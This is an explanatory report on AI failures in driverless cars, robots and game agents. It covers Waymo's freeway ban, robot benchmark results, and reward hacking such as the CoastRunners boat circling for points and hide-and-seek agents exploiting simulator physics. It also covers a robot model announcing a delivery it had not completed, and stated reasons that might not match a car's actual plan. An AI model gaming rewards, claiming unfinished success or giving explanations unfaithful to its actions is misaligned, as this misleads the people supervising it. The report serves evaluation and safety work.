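Police can close a lane without cones, as California Highway Patrol officers did on 6 November during a traffic break on Interstate 280, when they slowed and held traffic behind their cars while colleagues cleared debris. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a driverless Waymo edging towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitating until officers closed the gap. Rivers adds that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder. It then returned to the queue. The Highway Patrol told reporters that it had had no contact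 with Waymo before or after the encounter.

The cues in these cases looked very different. A sign closed the ramps in Phoenix, cones closed the Bay Area lanes, and a row of moving police cars held back traffic on Interstate 280. A person understands from each cue that a lane is unavailable, but software that has learned to recognise cones will not necessarily draw the same conclusion from patrol cars. A developer who fixes the response to one cue therefore has to test the others separately.

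It is also harder to keep cars away from unplanned closures than planned ones. An operator can remove planned roadworks from its maps using a highway authority's list, but no list can include a traffic break that officers decide on when debris falls from a lorry. Infobae points out that in cars that rely on detailed maps made in advance, a sudden change to the road makes the map conflict with the sensor data.

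On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. The restriction applies to both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working.

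The California DMV's statement cited the Interstate 280 encounter and three cars that entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The department stressed that both incidents followed an earlier restriction and earlier corrections. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates the Burlingame entries to 5 November. If that date is right, they were separate from the three entries on 9 November, and groups of three cars entered closures twice within five days.

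To regain access, Waymo has to give the DMV evidence that its cars detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road conditions. The DMV will then review the corrections. Waymo also suspended driverless freeway service in its other markets, where California has no authority, and said it would continue freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel. Service on ordinary streets continued, at more than half a million trips a week.

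Waymo has emphasised that the closed-lane entries hurt nobody. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* quotes a spokesperson describing the recalls as "standard steps" in validating the technology as it expands. The lack of injuries is weak evidence that the behaviour is safe, because workers on foot have little protection from a car at freeway speed, and whether one of them was in its path on a given night was partly luck. A crash rate would also leave out all eleven entries, so an operator needs to count dangerous behaviour as well as collisions.

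### Detecting a hazard and responding too weakly

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. Engadget places the incident in San Antonio, Texas. According to NHTSA's filing, the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. In describing the general defect, Waymo said a car "may slow but not stop" on faster roads.

The car detected the hazard but chose the wrong response, so it would have passed a test of perception alone. In the previous section's model of residual failures, such a case would have a detection rate close to 100% and a correct intervention rate close to zero, so a better camera would not help.

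Slowing is often a good response to uncertainty because it reduces the force of a collision and gives the car time to reassess. In deep water, however, a slow car can still lose its grip or float, so entering at a lower speed removes only part of the danger. Slowing before a flood is useful mainly because it makes stopping easier. On a wet road, assuming braking at 4 metres per second squared, a car needs about 40 m to stop from 40 mph and less than 6 m from 15 mph. A car that has slowed to 15 mph therefore has longer to assess the water, but before it reaches the edge it must decide whether to stop.

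The decision is difficult because the surface hides the depth. A puddle and a washed-out road can look the same in an image. Stopping for every puddle would make the car useless in rain, and on a fast road a stationary car might be struck from behind. Let *p* be the chance that the water is impassable, *W* the harm of driving into impassable water, and *S* the harm of stopping. Stopping is then the better choice when

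p × W > S

If driving into such water is 50 times as harmful as stopping, the car should stop when it estimates more than a 2% chance that such water is ahead. The threshold depends on the road. On an empty street, stopping does little harm (*S* is small), so the car should stop readily. On a busy road, *S* is larger, so the car should look for a safer option, such as turning off before the water or pulling onto high ground.

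Waymo restricted operation on the day of the incident, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads with a higher risk of flooding. This was a quick way to reduce exposure, but it depended on predicting where water would collect and did not change how the cars responded to water. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. The April restrictions therefore seem to have been too narrow, perhaps because they focused on faster roads. NHTSA wrote to Waymo that the permanent remedy was still under development and that the company would have to describe it in an amended report.

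### What vision-language models add

The filings on flooding and construction zones do not mention the vision-language model in Waymo's current system, and the public accounts of the November recalls do not connect it to those failures. It is unknown whether the model contributed to them.

Such a model, if it can read "ramp closed" and knows what a traffic break is, might understand a closure that an older detector would miss. But it can also give a fluent, plausible answer that depends little on the image, a failure that a conventional detector doesn't have.

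Driving is predictable enough that a model can often give an acceptable answer without using its visual input. For example, it can answer "slow down and watch for pedestrians" when asked what a car should do at a junction. Training rewards such answers because most traffic scenes are ordinary, but they don't help when an officer standing in the road overrules a green light.

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduces DriveBench, a benchmark that tests vision-language models on questions about road scenes. The researchers tested 12 models using 19,200 frames and 20,498 question-answer pairs covering perception, prediction, planning and the explanation of behaviour. The 17 test settings included clean images, 15 kinds of damaged image (such as fog, darkness, blur and camera faults) and no image at all.

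The condition without an image is the most revealing, because a model that needs to see the road should answer badly without a picture. Xie and colleagues found that models often still gave plausible answers, using general knowledge and hints in the wording of the question. Common scoring methods did not detect this, because an answer could resemble the reference answer without describing the actual scene.

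A developer can measure how much images improve a model's score by subtracting its score without images from its score with them. If a model gets 75% with images and 72% without, the images added only 3 percentage points, and the 75% is a very poor measure of its vision. A small difference can also mean that the questions are too easy to guess, so the test checks the benchmark as well as the model.

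The 12 models in DriveBench date from 2024 or earlier, so their results should not be taken to represent newer models, but the method can be applied to any model that accepts an image. DriveBench also found that models could sometimes recognise that an image was damaged. A system could then slow the car or ask for help, though a developer would have to check how often the model notices damage without being prompted.

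Answering questions about a road scene is also very different from driving through it. A model might describe a scene badly and still steer well, because it can plan its path using information that never appears in its description. It is more worrying that a model might write that it is waiting for a traffic officer while its planned path enters the junction. Anyone supervising the car by reading the model's stated reasons would then be wrong about what the car was about to do.

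NVIDIA suggests comparing the stated manoeuvre with the path, which would catch that contradiction but miss a wrong reason given for the right path. For example, a car might stop behind another vehicle and report that it stopped for the officer. It would pass the check because it did stop, even though it would have driven on if the other vehicle had not been there.

To find that fault, a tester has to change the scene. Removing the officer from a simulated image should change both the explanation and the path, while removing the other vehicle should change neither. If the car moves off when the other vehicle is removed, the officer was not the reason it stopped.

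## How robots controlled by multimodal models fail

A household robot told to put a cup in the dishwasher has to understand the request, find the cup, grasp it, carry it, set it in the rack and recognise that it has finished. Any of these stages can fail, and a cup left on the counter does not show which one did. The robot may have misunderstood the request or lost its grip on the cup.

### From the instruction to the rack

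A robot that has often loaded plates may load a plate even when told to do something else. *APT* (2026) reports a test in which a robot had to clear clutter, grasp an object and place it in a container. All 20 failures of π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence, concerned language, not physical execution. In 12, the robot performed the wrong step or changed steps at the wrong time, and in the other 8 it misidentified the target.

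The robot may also understand the task but choose the wrong object. *FIT-MAC* (2026) describes a robot told to pick up the bowl next to a cookie box. Its vision-language model selected a bowl beside a ramekin, and the controller grasped that one, an error that a better gripper would not have prevented. In another run, where a better gripper would have helped, the model selected the right bowl but the gripper repeatedly failed to grasp it until the task stalled.

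In some tests, robots fail mostly at grasping. *Failing Forward* (2026) classifies 424 failed attempts and attributes 63.0% to a failed grasp, 22.6% to the robot attempting nothing and 5.2% to the wrong object. This is almost the reverse of the result in *APT*, probably because the tasks differ in how easy they are to misunderstand. Developers therefore need to count failures on their robot's own task before deciding what to fix.

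After failing to grasp an object, a robot may still try to transport it. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026), which tests models on a small robot arm, lists this among its failure types. A robot loading a dishwasher, for example, would move its empty gripper over the rack and open it. In simulated tests described in *RoboHarness-RL* (2026), however, the robot never reported a success that the simulator's own check rejected, even though it had put an object down somewhere in 88% of its failed runs.

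Finally, a robot can complete its task unsafely, which a success rate does not show. For example, it may put a cup in the rack as requested when the cup is full of hot fat or a toddler is leaning on the open door. A success rate can also miss changes in the robot's behaviour that cause no harm. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) compares successful runs with and without disturbances, such as altered inputs, and finds that the robot's movements changed. The changes tended to be largest under the conditions that also reduced success most.

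People can cause many of these failures on purpose by manipulating what the robot sees, hears or reads.

### How a small error grows

Most VLAs learn by imitating skilled operators, who make few mistakes, so the training data contains few examples of recovering from one. Suppose a robot is placing a cup in a rack, and its gripper closes too far to the left and tilts the cup. The model's next command is less reliable because tilted cups rarely appear in the training data, and it may tilt the cup further and make the rim hit the rack.

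A simple calculation shows why this matters more in long tasks. Suppose a robot makes an error on a fraction ε of steps while the scene resembles its training data. After the first error the scene no longer does, and every later step is wrong too. Over *T* steps, the expected number of wrong steps is approximately

εT² / 2

as long as εT is small. If the robot always recovered immediately, the number would be εT. With ε = 0.001, a robot that never recovers makes about 5 wrong steps in a 100-step task and 19 in a 200-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the errors. With immediate recovery the figures are 0.1 and 0.2.

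Real robots fall between these extremes because they can see the results of their movements and correct some of them. How well they correct them may depend on the form of their commands. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, by rotating every movement command by up to 25 degrees, as if the camera had been miscalibrated against the arm. X-VLA, a model that outputs the position the hand should reach, succeeded in 96.8% of runs with the fault and 97.6% without it. The success rates of the seven other models that completed all the tests fell by between 19 and 38 percentage points.

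Cui and colleagues suggest that an arm given a target position can keep reducing any remaining error, while errors in relative commands ("two centimetres left") can add up. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one model that differs from the others in more than its commands. Their results on long tasks also fit with accumulating errors. When they moderately changed the robot's hardware or settings, every model tested on all four of LIBERO's sets of tasks scored 5 to 18 points lower on the longest tasks than on the rest. But longer tasks also offer more chances for independent mistakes, so the gap can't be attributed to accumulation alone.

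### Memorised motions

Researchers can find out what a robot responds to by changing the scene, as they can with a car. They have done this mostly in the LIBERO benchmark, whose four main suites contain ten tasks each. Models learn from 50 demonstrations of each task. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test scenes are almost identical to the training scenes, so a model can score above 90% by repeating the demonstrated movements.

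Zhou and colleagues' benchmark changes the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task or the surroundings. In one trial, they removed the bottle of salad dressing that the robot was supposed to fetch. The gripper still reached for the place where the bottle usually stood and closed on air. In another, they replaced the instruction with "xxx", and the robot still fetched the dressing.

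Some early LIBERO-PRO scores were misleading because the evaluation code read the instruction from a file name that still contained the original wording (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026, *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*). When a test changed the task, the robot received the old instruction but the simulator judged it by the new one. π0.5's success rate on changed tasks was about 1% on the benchmark's leaderboard and rose to 26% when it received the correct instruction.

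The table gives the corrected success rates for π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7, averaged over the four suites. Chen, Hou and colleagues ran each test 500 times per suite.

| What changed | π0.5 | GR00T-N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96% | 93% |
| Wording, with the same meaning | 96% | 92% |
| Appearance of objects | 87% | 77% |
| Positions of objects, swapped | 27% | 1% |
| The task | 26% | 20% |

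A robot can cope with new wording or a new colour by repeating the movement it learned, but that movement is wrong after a swap or a change of task. Averaging results across these two kinds of change would make both models look more adaptable than they are.

Chen, Hou and colleagues had a person label 381 runs designed to test what π0.5 did when conditions changed. The robot followed a familiar behaviour in 69% of the runs, usually the original task but sometimes another task from its training. It followed the new requirement, at least approximately, in 27%, and its behaviour was incoherent in 4%. A second person labelled 117 of the runs and agreed with the first in 91% of cases on whether the behaviour was familiar.

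In nine runs, the researchers put a different object in the target's usual place and then shifted it by 10 cm. The robot went to the wrong object every time but followed the shift accurately, so the "memorised" behaviour was more than blindly retracing a path. A robot with this fault would reach for a milk jug standing where the cup normally stands, and would adjust its hand to the jug. Someone watching the smooth movement might assume that the robot knew what it was doing.

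Studies of how these models use language appear to conflict. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, deleted the instruction, and the model OpenVLA-OFT still did about as well on one suite, which suggests that it ignored language. But Chen, Hou and colleagues found that changing the instruction could make π0.5 perform a different familiar task, so the instruction did affect that model.

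The scenes may explain the difference. In most LIBERO suites, the layout of the objects already identifies the task, so a model can succeed without using the instruction. In the Goal suite, ten tasks share one scene and only the instruction distinguishes them. In *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), researchers could read the requested object from a model's internal state, even though the arm usually went to the object the model had learned to pick up in that scene.

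A model can learn to reach for a location instead of an object when its training demonstrations are consistent with both. If the cup always stands to the left of the sink, "find the cup" and "reach to the left of the sink" fit the demonstrations equally well. More demonstrations from the same kitchen won't help if the cup is always in the same place.

Chen, Hou and colleagues tested how the variety of layouts in training demonstrations affects a real UR5e robot arm. After 400 demonstrations in one layout, the arm succeeded in all 40 trials with familiar positions but only 3 of 40 with new ones. When they spread 400 demonstrations over four layouts, it succeeded in 37 of 40 trials with familiar positions and 30 of 40 with new ones.

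### Cameras, lighting and worn hardware

Bumping a camera changes every image the model receives, even though the task stays the same. LIBERO-Plus tests such changes with 10,030 tasks that vary the camera viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, wording, lighting, background, image noise and the layout of objects. Fei and colleagues tested ten models. The success rate of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, fell from 94.2% to 15.8% with a different viewpoint and to 6.6% with a different starting pose, but only to 79.6% with different lighting.

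The models withstand changes in lighting partly because of a second camera on the robot's wrist. Three of them still succeeded in 43% to 67% of runs when the main camera was blacked out and the wrist camera was working. Among models that relied only on the main camera, success rates often fell by more than 50 percentage points when the lighting changed.

Newer models do much better on these tests. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports overall scores on LIBERO-Plus of 87.8% for its own model and 85.7% for π0.5. Changes of viewpoint and large rearrangements of the scene remain difficult for its model.

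Benchmarks that followed in late 2026 added faults that LIBERO-Plus leaves out, and success rates fell again. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with 22 disturbances at three strengths, in 93,800 runs including undisturbed ones. The disturbances lowered success rates from 79–97% to 40–63%. Blocking part of the camera's view reduced success the most, to about a third of the normal rate on average.

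Delaying the robot's commands cut success roughly in half. For every model tested, delaying commands did more harm than dropping some of them, probably because the scene had already changed by the time the robot acted on a late command. Delays therefore matter for any robot that receives its commands over a network.

Averages also hide failures that affect only some models. When Chen, Li and colleagues added distracting text to the instruction, two models fell below 2% of their normal success even at the mildest setting, while the other five kept 60% to 73%. An instruction such as "put the cup in the dishwasher, not the glass" might make one robot fail but not another.

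LIBERO-RIG focuses on changes to the robot's own hardware, including worn gripper pads, a loose camera mount and a controller running at the wrong speed. The eight models that Cui and colleagues tested on all four suites had an average success rate of 93.2% with normal hardware, 91.4% at the mildest level of change, 76.7% at the middle level and 50.9% at the highest. Slight wear therefore seems tolerable, but a robot that passed its tests when new may need testing again after a repair.

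The two benchmarks give conflicting results for a robot that receives false readings of its hand's position. Chen, Li and colleagues found this to be the second most damaging disturbance, while Cui and colleagues found that it had almost no effect at moderate strength. Both teams tested π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT. Differences in the strength of the noise, the versions of the models or the software connecting them to the simulator could explain the conflict. A developer should therefore repeat this test on the actual robot instead of relying on either result.

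### Whether newer models rely less on memory

Models have improved less at handling moved objects than at handling changes in viewpoint and lighting. *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) reports that its own model achieves 93% success on LIBERO-PRO's wording tests, but 18% when objects change position and 21% when the task changes. On the position tests, *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) reports an average of 42% for its own model and 21% for π0.5.

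The largest improvement comes from *RageVLA*, a company preprint by Singh and Kanjilal (2026). They rearranged LIBERO's demonstrations so that almost no object stayed in its original place, and gave the model an explicit list of objects with their positions. The model averaged 55% on the position and task tests, compared with about 26% for π0.5 in the corrected evaluation by Chen, Hou and colleagues. RageVLA has only 0.21 billion parameters. A version with an action module almost three times as large did hardly any better, which suggests that the varied data and the object list matter more than size.

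Singh and Kanjilal also checked whether the model used the positions. When they shuffled the positions in the list but left the camera images correct, success on one suite fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. The shuffling would not have affected a model that was replaying a memorised path. However, the company trained the model only once, so some of its advantage may be luck, and the training scenes used the same simulated objects as the tests. The result shows that a model can learn to find a familiar cup in a new place, which is easier than handling an unfamiliar cup in someone else's kitchen.

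### Recognising physical danger

Even a robot that can find and carry a cup perfectly needs to recognise when it should not do so. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test this judgement. The first, introduced in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), measured whether models understood everyday hazards. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the second, which has 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 images that are each paired with a limit on what the robot may do. The scenarios and videos draw on reports from American hospital emergency departments, and people supplied the reference answers.

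One test gives models scenarios such as a three-year-old with a pill from his grandmother's case in his mouth. The model has to name the likely injury and its severity, then judge whether a proposed action would reduce the risk. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the type of injury in 92.3% of written scenarios on average. The best score for judging the effect of an action was 74%. GPT-5's accuracy at recognising risks was 40 points lower in video than in text, and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27 points lower.

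A correct warning must also come early enough to prevent the injury. Jindal and colleagues asked models to identify the last moment when a humanoid robot could have prevented the accident in a video. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of the human answer in 56% of videos, and its average error was 0.75 seconds. A robot arm moving at 0.25 m/s covers about 19 cm in that time.

The models did worst at staying within the robot's own limits. For instance, a model was told that its robot could not lift anything over 20 kg and had to point to the objects it could lift. The models pointed to a forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of such tests. They did better with more time to reason, which a robot has before it lifts a box but not while a child is reaching for a knife. Smaller models, which are easier to run on the robot itself, generally did worse.

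These scores date from September 2025, before the newer ASIMOV-Agentic, and do not show how well current models perform. Answering correctly about a hazard is also necessary but not sufficient for safe behaviour, because the robot must notice the hazard without being asked about it and stop its arm in time.

### Language models directing a real robot

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested general language models on a physical robot in an ordinary building. The robot was a small wheeled platform with cameras and lidar but no arms, so the model only had to choose actions such as driving, taking a photograph or sending a message. The full task was to collect butter, bring it to someone and return to the charger. Five shorter tasks tested parts of it, and each model tried each task five times.

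Of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest completion rate, 40%, compared with 95% for three people who controlled the same robot through a web page. Each model had 30 runs, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over Claude Opus 4.1, which scored 37%, was one run. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google had trained specifically for reasoning about the physical world, completed only 27%. These scores are from October 2025, so they too come from an earlier generation of models.

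All the models failed every time to notice that the recipient had moved and ask where they were. They also tended to leave too early. Grok 4 announced that it had delivered the butter, then returned to its dock six seconds later without waiting for anyone to take the butter. This is the same fault as releasing an imaginary cup over the dishwasher, because in both cases the model treated an attempted action as a success.

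Sharrock and colleagues also found that a model would try to take the stairs if it hadn't been told that its robot body had wheels. Telling it solved that problem, but models often failed to distinguish stairs from ramps. One model approached some stairs to photograph them as a warning, misjudged its movement and drove the robot off the edge.

### Separating a model's fault from a control or guarding fault

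The fall shows why blaming a robot accident on "the AI" can be misleading. The model had a reasonable plan, to warn people about the stairs, but misjudged the movement. A conventional safeguard, such as a working edge sensor that cuts power to the wheels, can prevent such a fall whatever the model commands.

Many industrial arms repeat a fixed program and use no learned model. A worker can be hurt by entering an arm's reach while the arm has power. If a safety gate should have cut the power and didn't, the fault is in the guarding.

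A control fault can look like a mistake by the model. Cui and colleagues left OpenVLA-OFT unchanged but gave the arm's controller an estimate of the hand's position that was off by about 2 cm. The success rate fell from 96% to 47%. Someone watching the robot miss its target might have concluded that the model needed more training.

To find out why a robot moved dangerously, an investigator needs records of what the sensors detected, what the model commanded and how the motors moved, all with synchronized timestamps. If the command was safe but the movement was not, the fault was in the controller or the hardware. If the command was dangerous, the fault was in the model or its inputs, and the investigator should also ask why no speed limit, force limit or emergency stop prevented the harm.

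## How agents fail in games and simulated worlds, and how people watch them there

The developer of a game agent can often reload the saved position, replay the same key presses and watch a failure again, whereas someone investigating why a robot dropped a cup has to piece together the cause from sensor records. *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026), a test of how fast language models can finish nine games, explains that researchers use games because they are cheap and reproducible and have a clear measure of success. Some games also supply endless new situations. CoinRun, a simple platform game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), builds each level from a number called a seed, so a new seed gives a new level.

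Exact scoring has a drawback, however. Training pushes an agent towards whatever the score rewards, which may differ from what the developer wanted.

### Scores and physics that agents exploit

The best-known example is an agent that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and training strengthens those that earn reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets whenever they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

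Researchers call this specification gaming, meaning that the agent scores well without doing the intended task. A small correction may not help, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a full race takes two minutes and passes 40 targets, while the lagoon's three targets reappear every six seconds. Circling for two minutes earns 60 targets, so a bonus for finishing must be worth more than 20 targets to make racing the better choice. If the agent can circle for ten minutes, it earns 300 targets, and the bonus must exceed 260.

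Google DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, an extra payment that makes a task easier to learn. Such payments can change the best strategy unless they are "potential-based", which means that each move earns

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here *s* and *s′* are the situations before and after the move, Φ measures progress (such as distance along the course), and γ sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 1, a boat that circles back to where it started loses as much as it gained. This kind of shaping doesn't change which strategy is best for the final reward, so the developer still has to choose that reward correctly.

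OpenAI suggested other remedies, including having the agent learn from human players and asking people to rate its behaviour. A few ratings might have been enough to stop the circling. OpenAI also considered inferring a sensible reward from many similar games, but warned that an agent might learn from racing games that driving off the road is a minor fault and apply that lesson where the stakes are higher.

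A well-chosen score doesn't stop agents from exploiting loopholes in the simulated physics. OpenAI trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek. Hiders earned +1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker saw any of them, and seekers earned the opposite. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), the paper on the experiment, reports that hiders learned to use objects after about 25 million rounds and seekers learned to climb ramps after another 75 million.

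The seekers then learned to "surf" on boxes. Packt Hub, a technology news site, explains that agents moved by applying force to themselves, so a seeker standing on a box could grab it and ride it to the hiders. Seekers also learned to launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with an angled ramp, and hiders learned to push ramps out of the play area. When the researchers did not penalise leaving the area, hiders in rare cases took a box and ran away with it endlessly.

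The penalty changed the reward, but surfing required changing the physics, because the seekers were meant to catch hiders. A robot that learned to move in a simulator with a similar loophole would fail on a real floor. The problem wouldn't show in its simulator score, so somebody has to watch how the robot earns that score.

### A goal that fits only the training levels

An agent can also learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. In the game CoinRun, the only reward is for reaching a coin, which normally lies at the right-hand end of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on these levels and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

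This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its developers rewarded. An agent that fell into a pit would show a failure of capability instead. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous, because a capable agent can do more damage than one that gets stuck.

A success rate can hide the problem. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later experiment in which an agent trained in the standard way collected the coin in 59.13% of levels with random coin positions. A baseline agent, used to show how often a character gets the coin in passing, collected it in 55.50%. Better obstacle avoidance could plausibly explain the difference of less than four percentage points.

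More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when only 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of a level could find them anywhere in the level. In a maze, however, an agent looking for cheese kept heading for the upper right corner until the researchers spread the cheese over a fairly large region around that corner. The amount of variety needed therefore depends on the task.

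The agent may also follow the wrong one of two visual cues. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, leaving out those where the red line blocked the way. The reward had never distinguished colour from shape, so both choices were consistent with the training.

These agents were small networks that received no written instructions, but telling an agent its goal would not necessarily solve the problem. The robot arms in the previous section received instructions and still reached for an object's usual place. A tester should list the cues that always occurred together in training and separate them one at a time.

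### Loops and lost memory in long games

A role-playing game such as Pokémon can take days, whereas a level of CoinRun ends after at most 1,000 steps. In a game that long, an agent may fail because it forgets what it learned or keeps repeating past actions. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on the model of that name, describes an agent that finished a Pokémon game. Fujinuma and colleagues cite a time of 406.5 hours. The model can take in more than a million tokens (words or pieces of words), but once the agent's history grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, it tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans. Google calls this observation anecdotal.

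*SpeedrunBench* provides more systematic evidence that an agent's history can limit its performance. In one part of the test, models edit a complete list of button presses and replay the game to check whether the run is faster. Fujinuma and colleagues gave seven models a working but slow route of 9,498 frames, and none shortened it by more than 12%. When six models started without a route, five found ones about four to five times faster than their own edited versions. The sixth reached the goal only when given the slow route, so deleting an agent's history would not help every model.

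An agent can also fail because it has too little memory. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize, consists of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player must discover. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol played them badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the poor results to the harness, the software that supplies a model's observations, memory and tools and carries out its actions. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again at each move.

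When OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model also produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in blaming the harness, but the comparison uses the same model and games, so the settings are a convincing explanation for the higher score.

Summaries and notes can preserve an agent's mistakes as well as its discoveries. If an agent misreads the screen and notes that a door is locked, it may never try the door again. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes a system called Continual Harness that stores an agent's rules, facts and procedures separately. The system records what prompted each edit and the edit's purpose, and it keeps earlier versions. A supervisor can use these records to find when a false belief entered the notes and restore the last version without it.

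Finishing a game is poor evidence that an agent reads the screen well. When the developer of the Gemini agent removed all images during one part of the game, it played about as well as before, so the harness must have supplied enough information as text. The SIMA Team likewise says that the agent in Claude Plays Pokémon, a 2025 livestream of Anthropic's model, had access to the game's underlying state.

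Later agents need less help. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed with a harness that supplied only images. Strands Agents, which makes agent software, reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 also finished it from screenshots. But agents that play this way can still be slow. Fujinuma and colleagues measured how long models playing from screenshots took to win the first badge in Pokémon Blue. The human record is about 40,435 frames, or 11 minutes at 60 frames a second. Claude Opus 5 took 160,021 frames, GPT-5.6 Sol took 283,474, and Grok 4.6 took 477,140, or over two hours. A test that recorded only whether they won the badge would have given all three models the same score.

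### Two scores for one model on one day

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 under two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features for preserving reasoning and summarising long conversations. The table gives some of the scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

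| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. In these games, how the harness handled memory mattered more than the effort setting. The adapter runs were also faster and used fewer tokens on the games that both harnesses solved.

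Both scores are valid. The standard score is better for comparing models because each one gets the same support, while the adapter score better shows how Astra performs with the memory features OpenAI designed for it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that news coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the standard harness. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

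Other companies' harnesses may have similar effects. Strands Agents claims a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its own software, compared with an official score of 30.16%, but the vendor's result is unverified. Anyone choosing an agent should test the model and harness together, as they will be used, and test again when either changes.

The harness also affects what a supervisor can see. With the standard harness, testers could see Astra's notes, though the model wrote them in its own terse shorthand, such as "retract10 to2". The setup with the adapter scored higher, but it relied partly on preserved reasoning that ARC Prize could not read.

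### SIMA 2 in unfamiliar games

SIMA 2 uses a small Gemini model because it has to act in real time, whereas ARC-AGI-3's games wait for the player to move. The SIMA Team trained the model on human play, then used reinforcement learning on tasks whose success a program could check. Without game training, the same small model succeeded in only 3.2% of tasks, and the larger Gemini Pro in 7.0%. SIMA 2 roughly doubled the success rate of its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to experienced players in the games it had trained on.

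The SIMA Team also tested SIMA 2 on two games it had not trained on, the Viking survival game ASKA and a set of Minecraft tasks. It beat SIMA 1 by more than ten percentage points in each and completed tasks in 26 of the 50 Minecraft categories. People who had played other games but not these completed about 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks and 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks on their first attempts. The team concluded that SIMA 2's initial performance was approaching that of a human beginner.

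That is a low standard, because people learned the basics of a game within two or three tasks. The time limits, some as short as three seconds, also held people back. The SIMA Team warns against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison, since people tended to run out of time while the agent tended to explore badly. A supervisor who gave SIMA 2 more time might therefore see less improvement than if they gave a person more time.

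SIMA 2 can continue to learn without human demonstrations. One Gemini model sets a task, SIMA 2 attempts it, and another Gemini model scores the attempt from video on a scale of 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. SIMA 2 then trains on its scored attempts. At first it scored above 50 on less than a quarter of a fixed set of ASKA tasks, but it eventually did so on all of them. Its average score also passed that of experienced players.

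The same Gemini scorer that trained the agent also produced these results. An agent trained this way could learn to get high scores without doing the tasks well, much as the boat learned to hit targets. The SIMA Team had adjusted the scoring instructions to agree with human preferences, but only on a small set of videos. In a separate, more persuasive test, a person gave the instructions, and the improved agent got further than the original SIMA 2, building a shelter within an hour.

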